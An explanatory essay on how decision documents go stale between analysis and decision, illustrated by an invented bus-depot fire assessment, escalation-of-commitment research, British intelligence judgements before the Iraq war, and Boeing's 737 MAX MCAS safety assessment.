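# Decision documents that go stale when the evidence changes before the decision is made

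## What a stale decision document is and how one arises

Governments, companies and regulators base many of their most serious decisions on written analyses. Ministers read an intelligence assessment before they send troops abroad, an aviation authority reads a safety assessment before it certifies an aircraft, and an AI developer writes a risk report on the severe risks from its models and the safeguards against them. The facts may change between the date an analysis is finished and the date someone acts on it. A document is stale when its conclusion no longer follows from the available facts but decisions still rest on it. Age alone does not make a document stale, since a forty-year-old survey of bedrock may still be sound, while last week's count of free hospital beds is probably out of date.

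### An invented example

Suppose a bus company wants to charge forty battery buses overnight inside its depot. It hires an engineer to assess the fire risk. She considers facts up to 31 January 2025 and signs her report on 14 March. She concludes that the depot's sprinklers can contain a battery fire until the fire brigade arrives. This conclusion depends on the pressure in the water main under the street, which is five bar. On 9 May the water company writes to its business customers in the district to say that it is lowering the pressure to three bar to reduce leaks. On 2 June the bus company's board approves the purchase, and on 22 September the depot manager allows the first night of indoor charging. Both rely on the unchanged March report.

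The report is a decision document, a written analysis that someone with authority relies on to make a choice. Its evidence cut-off, the date after which the engineer took in no new facts, is 31 January, so its evidence was already at least six weeks old when she signed it. The figure of five bar is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the conclusion would change if it were wrong. Many other statements in the report are not load-bearing.

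2 June and 22 September are decision points, dates on which somebody relies on the document to make a choice. In June the board could still have decided not to buy the buses. By September the company owned them, but the manager could still have parked them outside. A document that is out of date at one decision point may therefore still be worth updating before the next.

The company lacked a revision trigger, which is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to reopen the document. The rule "If the supply falls below four and a half bar, the engineer reassesses before anyone charges a bus indoors" would have been enough. Such a rule is based on the idea of a material change, meaning a change in the thing assessed, its use or its surroundings that is large enough to affect the conclusion. A drop to 4.9 bar, for example, might not be large enough.

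Engineers sometimes present this kind of analysis as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. They call a reason to doubt any of its claims, inferences or evidence a defeater. The water company's letter is a defeater even if nobody at the depot recognizes it as one.

### Error and staleness

If a bus caught fire in October and the sprinklers failed, newspapers would probably say that the report was wrong, but that description could fit four quite different sequences of events.

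If the engineer misread the water company's table in February and the pressure was three bar all along, her conclusion never followed from the evidence. This is an error, not staleness, and better checking before the document was signed would have caught it.

A decision document can also go stale without the people relying on it knowing. Suppose the report was sound in March, the pressure fell in May, and the letter about the drop never reached the bus company. A rule about reopening the document would not have helped, because nobody there had a reason to apply it. The company needed a pressure gauge and a person to read it.

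Another possibility is that the letter arrived and somebody in the facilities office understood that sprinklers need pressure, but the report stayed the same because nobody had the duty, or perhaps the wish, to act on that knowledge. A revision trigger is a remedy for this case in particular.

In another scenario, the engineer issued a second version of her report on 20 May that advised against indoor charging, but the secretary who assembled the board's papers attached the March version. The analysis was current, but the board based its decision on a stale copy. The company needed to withdraw the old file, and more analysis would not have helped.

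All of these except the misread table are cases of staleness. Whether a document is stale or was defective from the start depends on what the evidence supported at the cut-off, not on whether the conclusion was true. A false conclusion can still be well founded on everything that anyone could have known at the time, and the document goes stale when better evidence comes in and people keep using it. Inquiries after an accident often have to settle this question between parties who want different answers. The engineer would rather that the facts had changed after she signed, while the man who filed the letter would rather that the report had been defective from the start.

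### What can change

In May, the circumstances around the depot changed while the depot and the buses stayed the same. The thing assessed can change too. Suppose the manufacturer delivers buses with batteries 50% larger than the brochure specified. The report no longer describes the buses that were delivered. A change like this should be the easiest kind to catch, because the people who make it know about it. But they often work in another firm or department, and they see a modest improvement in range without recognizing the change in fire hazard that a fire engineer would notice.

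A report can also go stale because the method of measuring improves. In July a laboratory publishes burn tests in which batteries of this type reignite hours after the flames have gone out, which older, shorter tests could not have shown. It is awkward to reopen the report for this reason, because anyone opposed can truthfully say that the main, the depot and the bus have not changed. AI developers face the same problem, because a released model's weights can stay fixed while better tools and prompts bring out abilities that the first tests missed.

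### Why nobody reopens the document

The engineer's contract ended when the company accepted her report. By May she has other clients, and the letter does not go to her. The board members are responsible for the decision rather than the analysis, and it would be odd for one of them to phone the water company. People therefore use the report between its signing and the last decision point, but nobody is responsible for keeping it up to date. In-house teams have a milder version of this problem, because the people who wrote one assessment usually start on the next as soon as someone senior has signed the first.

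Even if the letter reaches a man who remembers the report, he has to judge for himself whether three bar is low enough to matter, because the engineer recorded the pressure she used but not the pressure at which she would have changed her mind. Gradual change makes this worse. If the water company cut the pressure by a quarter of a bar each year, no single letter would look like a reason to act, though after eight years the loss would be the same two bar.

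Reopening a decision document is also a burden, and much of it falls on the person who asks for it. A new assessment might take six weeks. Meanwhile the order waits, the manufacturer may raise its price, and somebody has to explain to the board why the company paid for a report that lasted two months. If he keeps quiet and there is no fire, nobody will know. Asking can also damage his standing. Umphres (2020), in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, found that people rated decision makers who pressed on after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who did not. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings went the other way. Umphres also theorises that people grow more confident in their earlier judgements because they forget the evidence against them. If so, an author will see less reason to reopen a document than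 a stranger would.

Conditions are then lost as people copy and shorten the text. The engineer wrote that the sprinklers were adequate provided that the main delivered five bar. This became "adequate at present supply pressure" on her summary page, "fire protection: adequate" in the board's paper, and, by September, a tick on the depot manager's checklist. Each person shortened the text in good faith, but someone who has only the checklist and hears about the water pressure can't tell that it affects the ticked item.

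### Experiments on commitment to a failing course

Psychologists have tested one of these causes at length, people's reluctance to go back on their own choices. They call it escalation of commitment, which means persisting with an initial choice even as its results get worse. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) gave 240 business school students the role of a financial officer in a struggling company. Some of them first put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The others read that another officer had already made that choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered while the other declined, or declined further while the other recovered. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division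 funded first.

The students gave that division more money after bad results than after good ones, and more when they had chosen it themselves. They gave it the most when both were true. Staw also had participants write their names on each page of the case materials, a kind of sign-off that reinforced their sense of responsibility (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*).

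Later attempts to reproduce Staw's finding have had uneven success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only the condition in which a person's own choice turns out badly, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave a translation of Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, got a mixed result from 400 Americans. The table compares the three main experiments. The percentages are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in allocations associated with a factor after setting aside what the other factors explain. The percentages for Staw are those Dhanda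 and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of having made the first choice | Effect of bad results | Extra effect of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | 240 | More money to that division (5.7%) | More money (7.1%) | Yes (2.3%) |
| Economics and Business Review | 365 | None (0.0%) | Less money (1.6%) | None (0.0%) |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 400 | More money to that division (4.0%) | Less money (6.7%) | None (0.3%) |

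So neither replication reproduced the most striking part of the original, that failure makes people invest more money. Białek and his co-authors describe their effect of results as consistent with Staw's, but it runs in the opposite direction on the figures that Dhanda and colleagues give. One replication did reproduce the effect of responsibility. The Polish version also left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their first choice, because the experimenters thought it would muddle the test. That is a pity for the study of documents, since anyone who writes an assessment has produced a written justification.

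The wider evidence is also mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one further attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, with a mixed outcome. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes did find the broader sunk-cost effect, the tendency to let money already spent weigh on the next choice, but its size varied by type of decision. Professionals may behave differently from students. Geologists who worked through oil-drilling scenarios were less willing to fund another well the more dry ones had come before it.

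In the American replication, people who had chosen the division themselves gave it an average of $8.41 million of the new money after bad results, and people who had inherited the choice gave it $6.99 million. Both sums are under half of the $20 million, so even the choosers moved away from the failing division, though less far than the inheritors. After good results the figures were $11.49 million and $9.02 million, so the gap between the groups was, if anything, wider when there was no failure to explain away. Dhanda and colleagues count this as support for self-justification, but the results fit at least as well with a lasting preference, in which people who picked a division had liked something about it and went on liking it. An author's loyalty to her own report could come from either, and a fresh reader would be some help against both.

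These findings have limited application to organisations. In the experiment, the person who must decide has the bad news in front of them, has full authority to respond, and can do so in a minute. At the bus company, the letter stopped at the facilities office and never got that far, which could have happened even if nobody felt committed to anything. The experiments also measure how people allocate imaginary money, not whether anyone amends a document when the evidence changes.

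*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) is a field study of commercial lending, where the bank's rating of a borrower's risk is a small decision document. Monitoring lenders more closely and handing the loan to a new decision maker both reduced escalation, the tendency to commit more to a choice that is going badly. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower when faced with these interventions, and then committed more to the same borrower. If a revision trigger takes a document out of its author's control, the author has a reason to find that nothing material has changed. Dunegan, a management researcher at Cleveland State University, tested in a working organisation two methods of reducing escalation that had been recommended mostly on the basis of experiments with students. He found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone other than the person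 who made the first one, and no support for lowering the risk that the project fails.

Laboratory evidence on the remedies is also thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, the atlas entry for a well-known comparison of ways to reduce escalation, lists a single replication, from 2021, which failed although the experimenters kept as close to the original materials as they could. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), a review of the early research, describes the causes of escalation as complex and often conflicting. The setting seems to matter a good deal, even for language models. Barkett and colleagues gave a version of the escalation task to OpenAI's o4-mini, which cut funding to failing divisions when it worked alone, but pairs of instances told to decide as peers escalated in 99.2% of runs.

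### The opposite danger

After a fire, a company may decide to reopen every assessment whenever a new fact turns up. This rule also fails, because new facts can keep interrupting the revision. Suppose that relevant facts arrive at random, one every four weeks on average, and that a revision takes six weeks. If the engineer starts over with each new fact, she finishes only after six weeks without one. The expected wait is (e^(λT) − 1)/λ, where λ is the rate at which facts arrive and T is the time a revision needs. That is about fourteen weeks for a six-week revision and about seventy-six weeks for a twelve-week revision. If the engineer ignores three facts in four as too small to matter, the expected wait for the twelve-week revision falls to about eighteen weeks.

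Real engineers can absorb some news without starting again, so these numbers overstate the problem. But the formula shows that the wait grows exponentially with the length of the revision, so a rule of endless reopening does the most harm to thorough analyses, which are the ones most worth using. The rule also lets an opponent who can produce a new fact every month keep delaying the project. While it waits, the company keeps running its old diesel buses, and nobody reassesses their risks.

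Persisting with a failing project is a mistake, but so is abandoning a promising one too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that these two kinds of past failure affect later escalation differently. Organisations, too, may write their rules for revision in response to their last mistake.

The usual way to avoid endless revision is to set a threshold for when a document must be updated, as the US Supreme Court did in the dispute over the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. People then knowingly accept some out-of-date details. By September, the engineer's report may be wrong about the number of buses, the depot manager's name and the price of sprinkler heads, but the company can still rely on it as long as somebody is monitoring the water pressure.

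## British intelligence assessments before the Iraq war

Britain went to war in Iraq in March 2003 on intelligence judgements from the previous September. In the meantime, United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq and reported their findings publicly, and Britain's foreign intelligence service had learned that one of its sources had been lying. Officials wrote many papers about Iraq during those months, but the official Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, found that nobody in the intelligence committee or the policy departments had examined the possibility that Iraq might no longer have weapons of mass destruction.

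### The judgements of September 2002

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) brings together the intelligence agencies and the main policy departments, and gives ministers an agreed view of what the evidence shows. About thirty Cabinet Office officials, known as the Assessments Staff, were responsible for central assessment, drawing on secret reports, diplomatic messages and published material, according to the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). Lord Butler's committee carried out the review after searches in occupied Iraq had failed to find stockpiles.

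On 9 September 2002 the JIC issued an assessment of Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. Its task was to assess how Iraq might use such weapons if attacked, not whether it had any. Fifteen days later the government published a dossier for Parliament and the public, which the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, had produced and the committee had approved. The dossier said that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, had military plans to use them, and kept up to twenty missiles with a range of 650 kilometres. It also said that Iraq was seeking nuclear materials but could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

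In his foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, went further, writing that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The JIC had judged that Iraq was producing agents, the toxic substances themselves, which is a weaker claim than that it was producing finished weapons.

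Even the weaker claim relied on a report of 11 September from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), Britain's foreign intelligence service. SIS described the source as new and "on trial", and had no direct contact with the person who supposedly had access to the Iraqi programme. The report still reassured Scarlett and Julian Miller, the head of the Assessments Staff, about the judgements on production and plans for use. The technical experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who might have tested its claims, did not see it.

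### Iraq's declaration

On 8 November a Security Council resolution gave Iraq thirty days to declare all its weapons programmes, and inspections resumed on 27 November. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, which looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections.

British officials thought they knew what Iraq would say in its weapons declaration. On 21 November Scarlett told Sir David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, of new intelligence that Iraq meant to admit to a small part of its illegal programmes and overwhelm the inspectors with documents about lawful industry. By the end of the month further reports indicated that Iraq would leave its banned weapons out of the declaration. The declaration arrived on 7 December and matched the forecast, with about 7,000 pages on missiles alone and a denial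 that Iraq had any banned weapons. On 16 December Blair told President Bush that it was "patently false".

The JIC issued its initial assessment two days after that conversation, before anyone had translated all of the Arabic. It judged that Iraq had not answered the questions earlier inspectors left open in 1999, that the new material found so far did not alter British assessments, and that Iraq had not tried to address the points in the September dossier. The Iraq Inquiry objected that this last judgement made the dossier a test for Iraq, when it was the UN's job to set the test.

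An honest declaration could also fail this test. The JIC listed mobile plants for making biological agents among the declaration's omissions. Britain's information about them came largely from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, whose reports SIS withdrew in 2004. If Iraq had no such plants, a truthful declaration would have omitted them too.

According to the minutes of the 18 December meeting, there would be "a fuller assessment in due course", but it had no date. The Butler Review found that the JIC made no further assessment of the declaration, despite its importance in deciding whether Iraq had broken its obligations, and called this odd. The Iraq Inquiry endorsed the finding in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*.

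The committee issued papers on Iraq until 19 March, but it took the weapons as given and assessed how the regime would behave under pressure and how it might fight in the south, in the north and around Baghdad. On 3 January Scarlett and Manning agreed to retest the committee's "standing judgements" on Iraq. They listed the cohesion of the regime and the attitudes of neighbouring states and of the Kurds and other opponents, but not the weapons.

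### The inspectors' reports

On 27 January Blix gave the Security Council a harsh account of Iraq's conduct. His inspectors had found chemical rocket warheads in a fairly new bunker and nuclear documents in a scientist's home, and Iraq's declaration seemed to contain no new evidence to settle the old questions. Ministers were still working from September's material. On 24 January Scarlett had sent Downing Street a list of points for Blair to use in public, explaining that most of it was repackaged from the dossier. In a television interview on 26 January Blair said "we know" that there was something like 350 tonnes of chemical warfare agent. Earlier inspectors had listed about that much as unaccounted for, and Blix reminded Blair on 6 February that this did not mean it was there.

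Blix's next report, on 14 February, was more awkward for the British position. UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. It had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples and tested three-quarters of them, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Blix warned the Council against concluding that missing items existed, though he did not rule it out. He also reported that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range.

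All of this was public, and the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, heard it in person. In the private session afterwards, he argued that if Britain had no evidence that Iraq had destroyed the material, it had to assume the material existed. In London that month, Scarlett briefed members of the Cabinet from a text that started from the dossier. Officials acknowledged in the text that there had been very little significant new intelligence on Iraq's weapons capabilities since September. On 20 February, Blix told Blair by telephone that perhaps there was not much to find in Iraq after all, and Blair replied that British intelligence was clear.

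By 7 March the two accounts differed even more. Blix told the Council that his teams could now carry out professional, unannounced inspections throughout Iraq, that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January, and that Iraq was destroying the prohibited missiles. He still did not call this immediate co-operation. ElBaradei reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. A month earlier he had told Blair that the uranium reports were disturbing because Iraq could have only one reason to import it, but he changed his account after his inspectors checked the documents. On 4 March the Foreign Office had warned Downing Street that the IAEA was about to close its nuclear file on Iraq.

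The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the JIC's judgements should have been formally reassessed, given how much depended on them. Blix's February report might have prompted a reassessment, and his March report should have. Ministers and officials had not asked the JIC to review its judgements on Iraq's capabilities since the assessment of 9 September, and the committee had not proposed a review. There was time for at least a short one, since the JIC had taken eleven days to assess Iraq's declaration in December and had the same amount of time between Blix's March report and the vote in Parliament.

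### What SIS learned about its source

While Blix was reporting in public, the support for the claim about continued production was weakening in private. On 23 September, SIS had issued a second report from the new source, which described nerve agent in hollow glass spheres. In early October, SIS was warned that chemical munitions do not typically use glass containers and that the film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in this form. SIS had noticed the resemblance, but there were some precedents for glass, and it planned to pursue the matter when more material arrived.

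The material did not arrive. On 9 December officers were questioning whether the source had made up some or all of his dealings with the sub-source, whose knowledge the reports depended on. In a record of 18 February 2003, SIS described the source as having lied to it over a period of time. By 3 March SIS had concluded that there was no further material and decided to try to reach the sub-source directly.

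Sir Richard Dearlove, the chief of SIS, had told Blair in September that the source was potentially important but unproven. On 19 December he told Straw that the outcome was still uncertain, and that the sub-source definitely existed but might not have written up the intelligence as claimed. The Iraq Inquiry found that SIS did not tell Downing Street or others in February that the source had been lying. On 3 April, with the war under way, SIS reissued both reports to a wider readership, and it did not withdraw them until 29 July.

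In the invented example, the bus company's letter about water pressure went no further than an office where nobody had a duty to act on it. SIS was in a better position because it had sent the September reports to a short list of named readers, so it knew who was relying on them.

### The advice of 17 March and the vote

Shortly before the invasion, Manning asked Scarlett how strong the evidence was that Saddam Hussein had the weapons. The Iraq Inquiry acknowledges that this was the right question, but it came very late. In his reply on 17 March, Scarlett started with Iraq's past programmes, conceded that past possession was not enough evidence, and then turned to intelligence from intercepts, imagery and human sources. He described the human reporting as clear and consistent, although less complete on chemical and biological weapons than on missiles. He concluded that Iraq had chemical and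 biological weapons, could deliver them and could make more. By then SIS had known for about a month that the source behind its September reports had lied.

The JIC never formally considered this advice, and the government later found no evidence that the final version had gone to anyone outside Downing Street. Manning passed it to Blair on 18 March, explaining that he had wanted Blair to have it before action began, and Blair wrote back, "Good."

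The House of Commons approved military action on 18 March 2003. Apart from ministers and a few members briefed by John Scarlett, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), MPs had to rely on two government publications, the September dossier and a February paper on Iraqi concealment. Officials had taken part of the February paper from an academic's article without attribution, and nobody had reassessed the weapons to write it. The next day, the JIC reviewed its earlier judgements in a short note and again concluded that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons.

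### Why the gaps looked like confirmation

The official inquiries did not find deliberate deceit. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that Butler's committee found no evidence that officials had deliberately distorted the JIC's reports. The committee did find that officials had relied too heavily on doubtful human sources, which SIS had not examined closely enough. So part of the September judgement was defective from the start, and it later went stale as well.

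The Butler Review traced the committee's inaction over the declaration to the intelligence of late November. Officials had predicted a long, evasive document, and when they received one, it seemed to confirm the belief behind the prediction. But Iraq would also have produced a declaration with little substance if it had nothing left to declare and had lost or destroyed the records. Iraq's ambassador made this argument to the Security Council on 14 February.

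British officials read other evidence in the same way, so that hardly any inspection result could count against their original judgement. In October the JIC judged that Saddam was confident of preventing the inspectors from finding anything before spring. After the inspectors had found little, Scarlett wrote on 17 March that the result was disappointing but not wholly unexpected. The JIC took what they did find in January as exposing Iraqi deception. In late November a reliable source reported second-hand that Saddam had ordered his officials to give the inspectors no grounds to complain of obstruction. Analysts treated this as part of the concealment plan, and the Iraq Inquiry found no sign that they had considered whether he might intend to co-operate.

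Weak reports also accumulated outside the formal process. Tim Dowse, then head of the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, told the Iraq Inquiry that a fairly steady stream of low-level reports about concealment came in from the end of 2002 almost until the invasion. He said the JIC might have considered them not very strong if it had analysed them. Instead, a new one every few days strengthened the view that there were weapons to find. The Butler Review explains why such an accumulation can mislead. Two reports can fit together without confirming each other. For example, an agent may report that a factory is operating, and a photograph may show trucks moving around it, but both may rest on the same outward activity.

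From December, much of the effort went into finding proof that would persuade other people. Blair wrote to his staff on 4 January that "we all know" the declaration was a lie, though proving it would be hard. SIS pressed its sources for a major find, and officials spoke of a "silver bullet". The government's commitment to the position it had already taken in public may have added to this. People looking for proof of a conclusion tend to treat an empty site as a reason to search harder.

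### Whether a reassessment would have mattered

A simple calculation suggests that an honest review in February would not have concluded that Iraq had no weapons. Suppose an analyst began in November with a 90% belief that the weapons existed, and let q be the chance that the search would produce decisive evidence by March if they did exist. After a search without such evidence, the analyst's belief should fall to 0.9(1 − q) / (0.9(1 − q) + 0.1). Dearlove gave two estimates that can serve as rough values for q. In mid-December he put the chance of an operation producing a defector or decisive evidence at about 20%, and in January he told Blair that the odds of finding a "silver bullet" were even. The analyst's belief would fall to 88% using the first estimate and 82% using the second. For it to fall below half, q would have to exceed 89%.

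The starting figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the prohibited missiles, the empty warheads and the discovery that a source had lied. But it shows that a careful analyst could have gone on believing in the weapons after Blix's reports. It also shows that an analyst who began at 100%, never considering that the weapons might not exist, would have stayed there whatever the inspectors reported.

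Well-informed people outside the British government still believed that Iraq had prohibited weapons or programmes. On 6 February Blix told Straw that in his personal judgement Iraq had prohibited programmes, and that it could certainly restart biological ones quickly. In a telephone call on 20 February he raised the possibility that there was little to find, but said he still tended to think Iraq was hiding some weapons. Scarlett told the president of Chile that the French assessment was similar to Britain's. Even Robin Cook, the former foreign secretary who resigned from the government over the war on 17 March, told Parliament that Iraq probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions. He doubted that it had anything that could strike a distant city, and he asked why the matter had become urgent.

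After a reassessment, the Joint Intelligence Committee would probably still have said that Iraq was likely to have some chemical or biological weapons. The reassessment should have weakened the claim of continued production, because the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) could no longer vouch for the report of 11 September. It could also have stated plainly how much rested on inference from Iraq's past behaviour. It would not necessarily have discredited Curve Ball or the source of the dossier's claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes, since SIS did not withdraw their reports until September 2004.

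The effect on the decision is harder to judge. By 26 January Blair was arguing in public that Iraq's failure to co-operate fully would justify force even if nobody found a weapon. A senior SIS officer told the Iraq Inquiry that by early 2003 he had no doubt the Americans would invade, and that Britain's dilemma was whether to stand with them. A more cautious JIC paper would have changed neither consideration. But the government had put the committee's authority behind the dossier to win over Parliament and the public, and Lord Turnbull, the Cabinet Secretary, recalled that the presentation of the intelligence had strongly influenced ministers' views. Blair might well have gone ahead anyway, but some ministers and MPs would have had a weaker case before them, and nobody can say how many would have voted differently.

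### Changes to assessment practice

The first new rules came before the war, when the February paper had embarrassed the government. On 11 February, Sir David Omand, the government's security and intelligence co-ordinator, told officials to clear the exact wording of any attributed intelligence with both the agency that supplied it and the Assessments Staff. After the Butler Review, the government promised in March 2005 to separate its own case from the JIC's assessment whenever it presented intelligence. The JIC issued a review of its 2002 judgements in December 2004, twenty-one months after the invasion.

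In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry added that anyone writing such documents should state how robust the evidence is and how likely an event is, separate facts from beliefs, and watch for suppositions that come to be treated as certain through repetition. It also proposed that an independent body, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, should examine the underlying intelligence after a government has used it publicly to support a decision.

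These measures would make a document more candid when it is issued, and later scrutiny would help whoever writes the next one. But they do not require anyone to reopen a judgement between its publication and the decision. The Iraq Inquiry came closest to such a requirement in finding that SIS had a responsibility to tell the main readers of its reports in good time when doubts arose about an important source.

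## The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment after the flight-control system changed

Boeing had better access to the facts about the 737 MAX than British officials had to the facts about Iraq's weapons in early 2003, because the change was to Boeing's own aircraft. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control function about four times its earlier range of movement and allowed it to act at low speed. Several safety documents continued to describe the earlier version. Two MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the function had repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

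### What MCAS and its safety assessment were for

Boeing made the MAX by fitting larger engines to an airliner whose first version dates from 1967. To keep the engines clear of the ground, it mounted them higher and further forward on the wings. This placement tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Test pilots also felt the control column go slack during a tight high-speed turn that the FAA makes them fly, although the rules require the force to increase smoothly.

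Boeing's remedy was mainly software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage reported too high an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

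A manufacturer writes a system safety assessment to show that the failure of a system will not endanger the aircraft more than the rules allow. As part of this work, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They ask what would happen if a function stopped working, or worked when it should not, and grade the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, where catastrophic means that people are expected to die. The grade determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training, as Sumwalt (2019) explained to the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX*. He was then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

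### The redesign of March 2016

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed with both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, a combination that airline passengers almost never experience. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let it act in ordinary flight without a high g-force.

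The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who agreed to the redesign. Democratic staff wrote the report, often in prosecutorial language, but it draws on interviews and internal Boeing records. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the design, but no engineers reported directly to him.

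A second major source is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* reports that Boeing had not updated the preliminary safety assessment or the certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. The table combines the panel's findings with the House committee's.

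| Document | What happened after the redesign | What the FAA knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's internal MCAS requirements sheet | Boeing revised it the same day and three more times by June 2018 | Boeing found no record of having sent it |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not add the low-speed function | FAA staff worked from the old description |
| Stabiliser safety analysis | Boeing submitted a revision in November 2016 | The FAA accepted it in December and delegated its approval to Boeing |
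| Flight crew manual | Boeing asked to remove MCAS from it | The FAA agreed, through an official who did not know of the redesign |

Boeing had a current description of MCAS, but it was in an internal document. Unlike in the bus company's case, where the secretary attached the wrong version of a report, the regulator and Boeing worked from different sets of papers, and only Boeing's contained the new figure.

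In its defence, Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA on numerous occasions that MCAS now covered low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new range. But watching a system work as intended reveals little about what it does when a sensor fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another, and that its engineers could not have learned from the formal documents how far the system could move the stabiliser or which signals it used. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and too late to influence the design.

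### How the earlier figures shaped later choices

After the March 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and Boeing decided to keep the same grade, according to a note in the NTSB report attached to Sumwalt's testimony. Part of the problem was that Boeing moved the stabiliser in these tests as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the broken sensor that might have caused the movement. In the accident flights, the false sensor reading also shook the control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the airline crews had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots faced.

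The grade also relied on pilots responding quickly. FAA guidance often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. It was written for test pilots, who know what is about to happen, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to use it as a design assumption about airline crews. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when pilots watched the autopilot constantly, and the review found no studies to support it.

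The redesign made this old assumption much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so an activation that stopped at the old limit of 0.6 degrees would have ended after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could continue for about 9.3 seconds. The stabiliser would move 1.1 degrees if the pilot responded after four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. The flight recorders from the two accidents show that the first activations lasted ten and nine seconds.

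Boeing already had evidence that some pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and judged the result catastrophic. The engineer who reported this asked whether the hazard should get the highest severity rating, assuming that not all pilots would recognise it in time. Boeing recorded the result in six versions of its internal requirements sheet between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees who prepared, reviewed or received the sheets were authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but no specific rule required them to report the result to the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had.

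This evidence predates the redesign, so the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was poorly founded from the start. The description of MCAS in the certification plans, by contrast, went stale on a known date. A duty to update documents would have corrected the description, but someone would still have had to challenge the assumption.

The MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. When MCAS also needed a high g-force to activate, a false angle reading in level flight should not have been enough to trigger it. The redesign removed the g-force requirement, and under the hazard grade, Boeing did not have to replace it with a comparison between the two sensors. The version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker used at least two sensors, had less power over the stabiliser, and moved it only once per activation.

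Boeing treated an MCAS failure in some of the more extreme flight conditions as hazardous, and its probability had to be no higher than one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had counted a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aircraft being in those conditions towards this target, which left a target of one in ten thousand for the system itself. The panel considered this a misuse of guidance intended for choosing flight tests.

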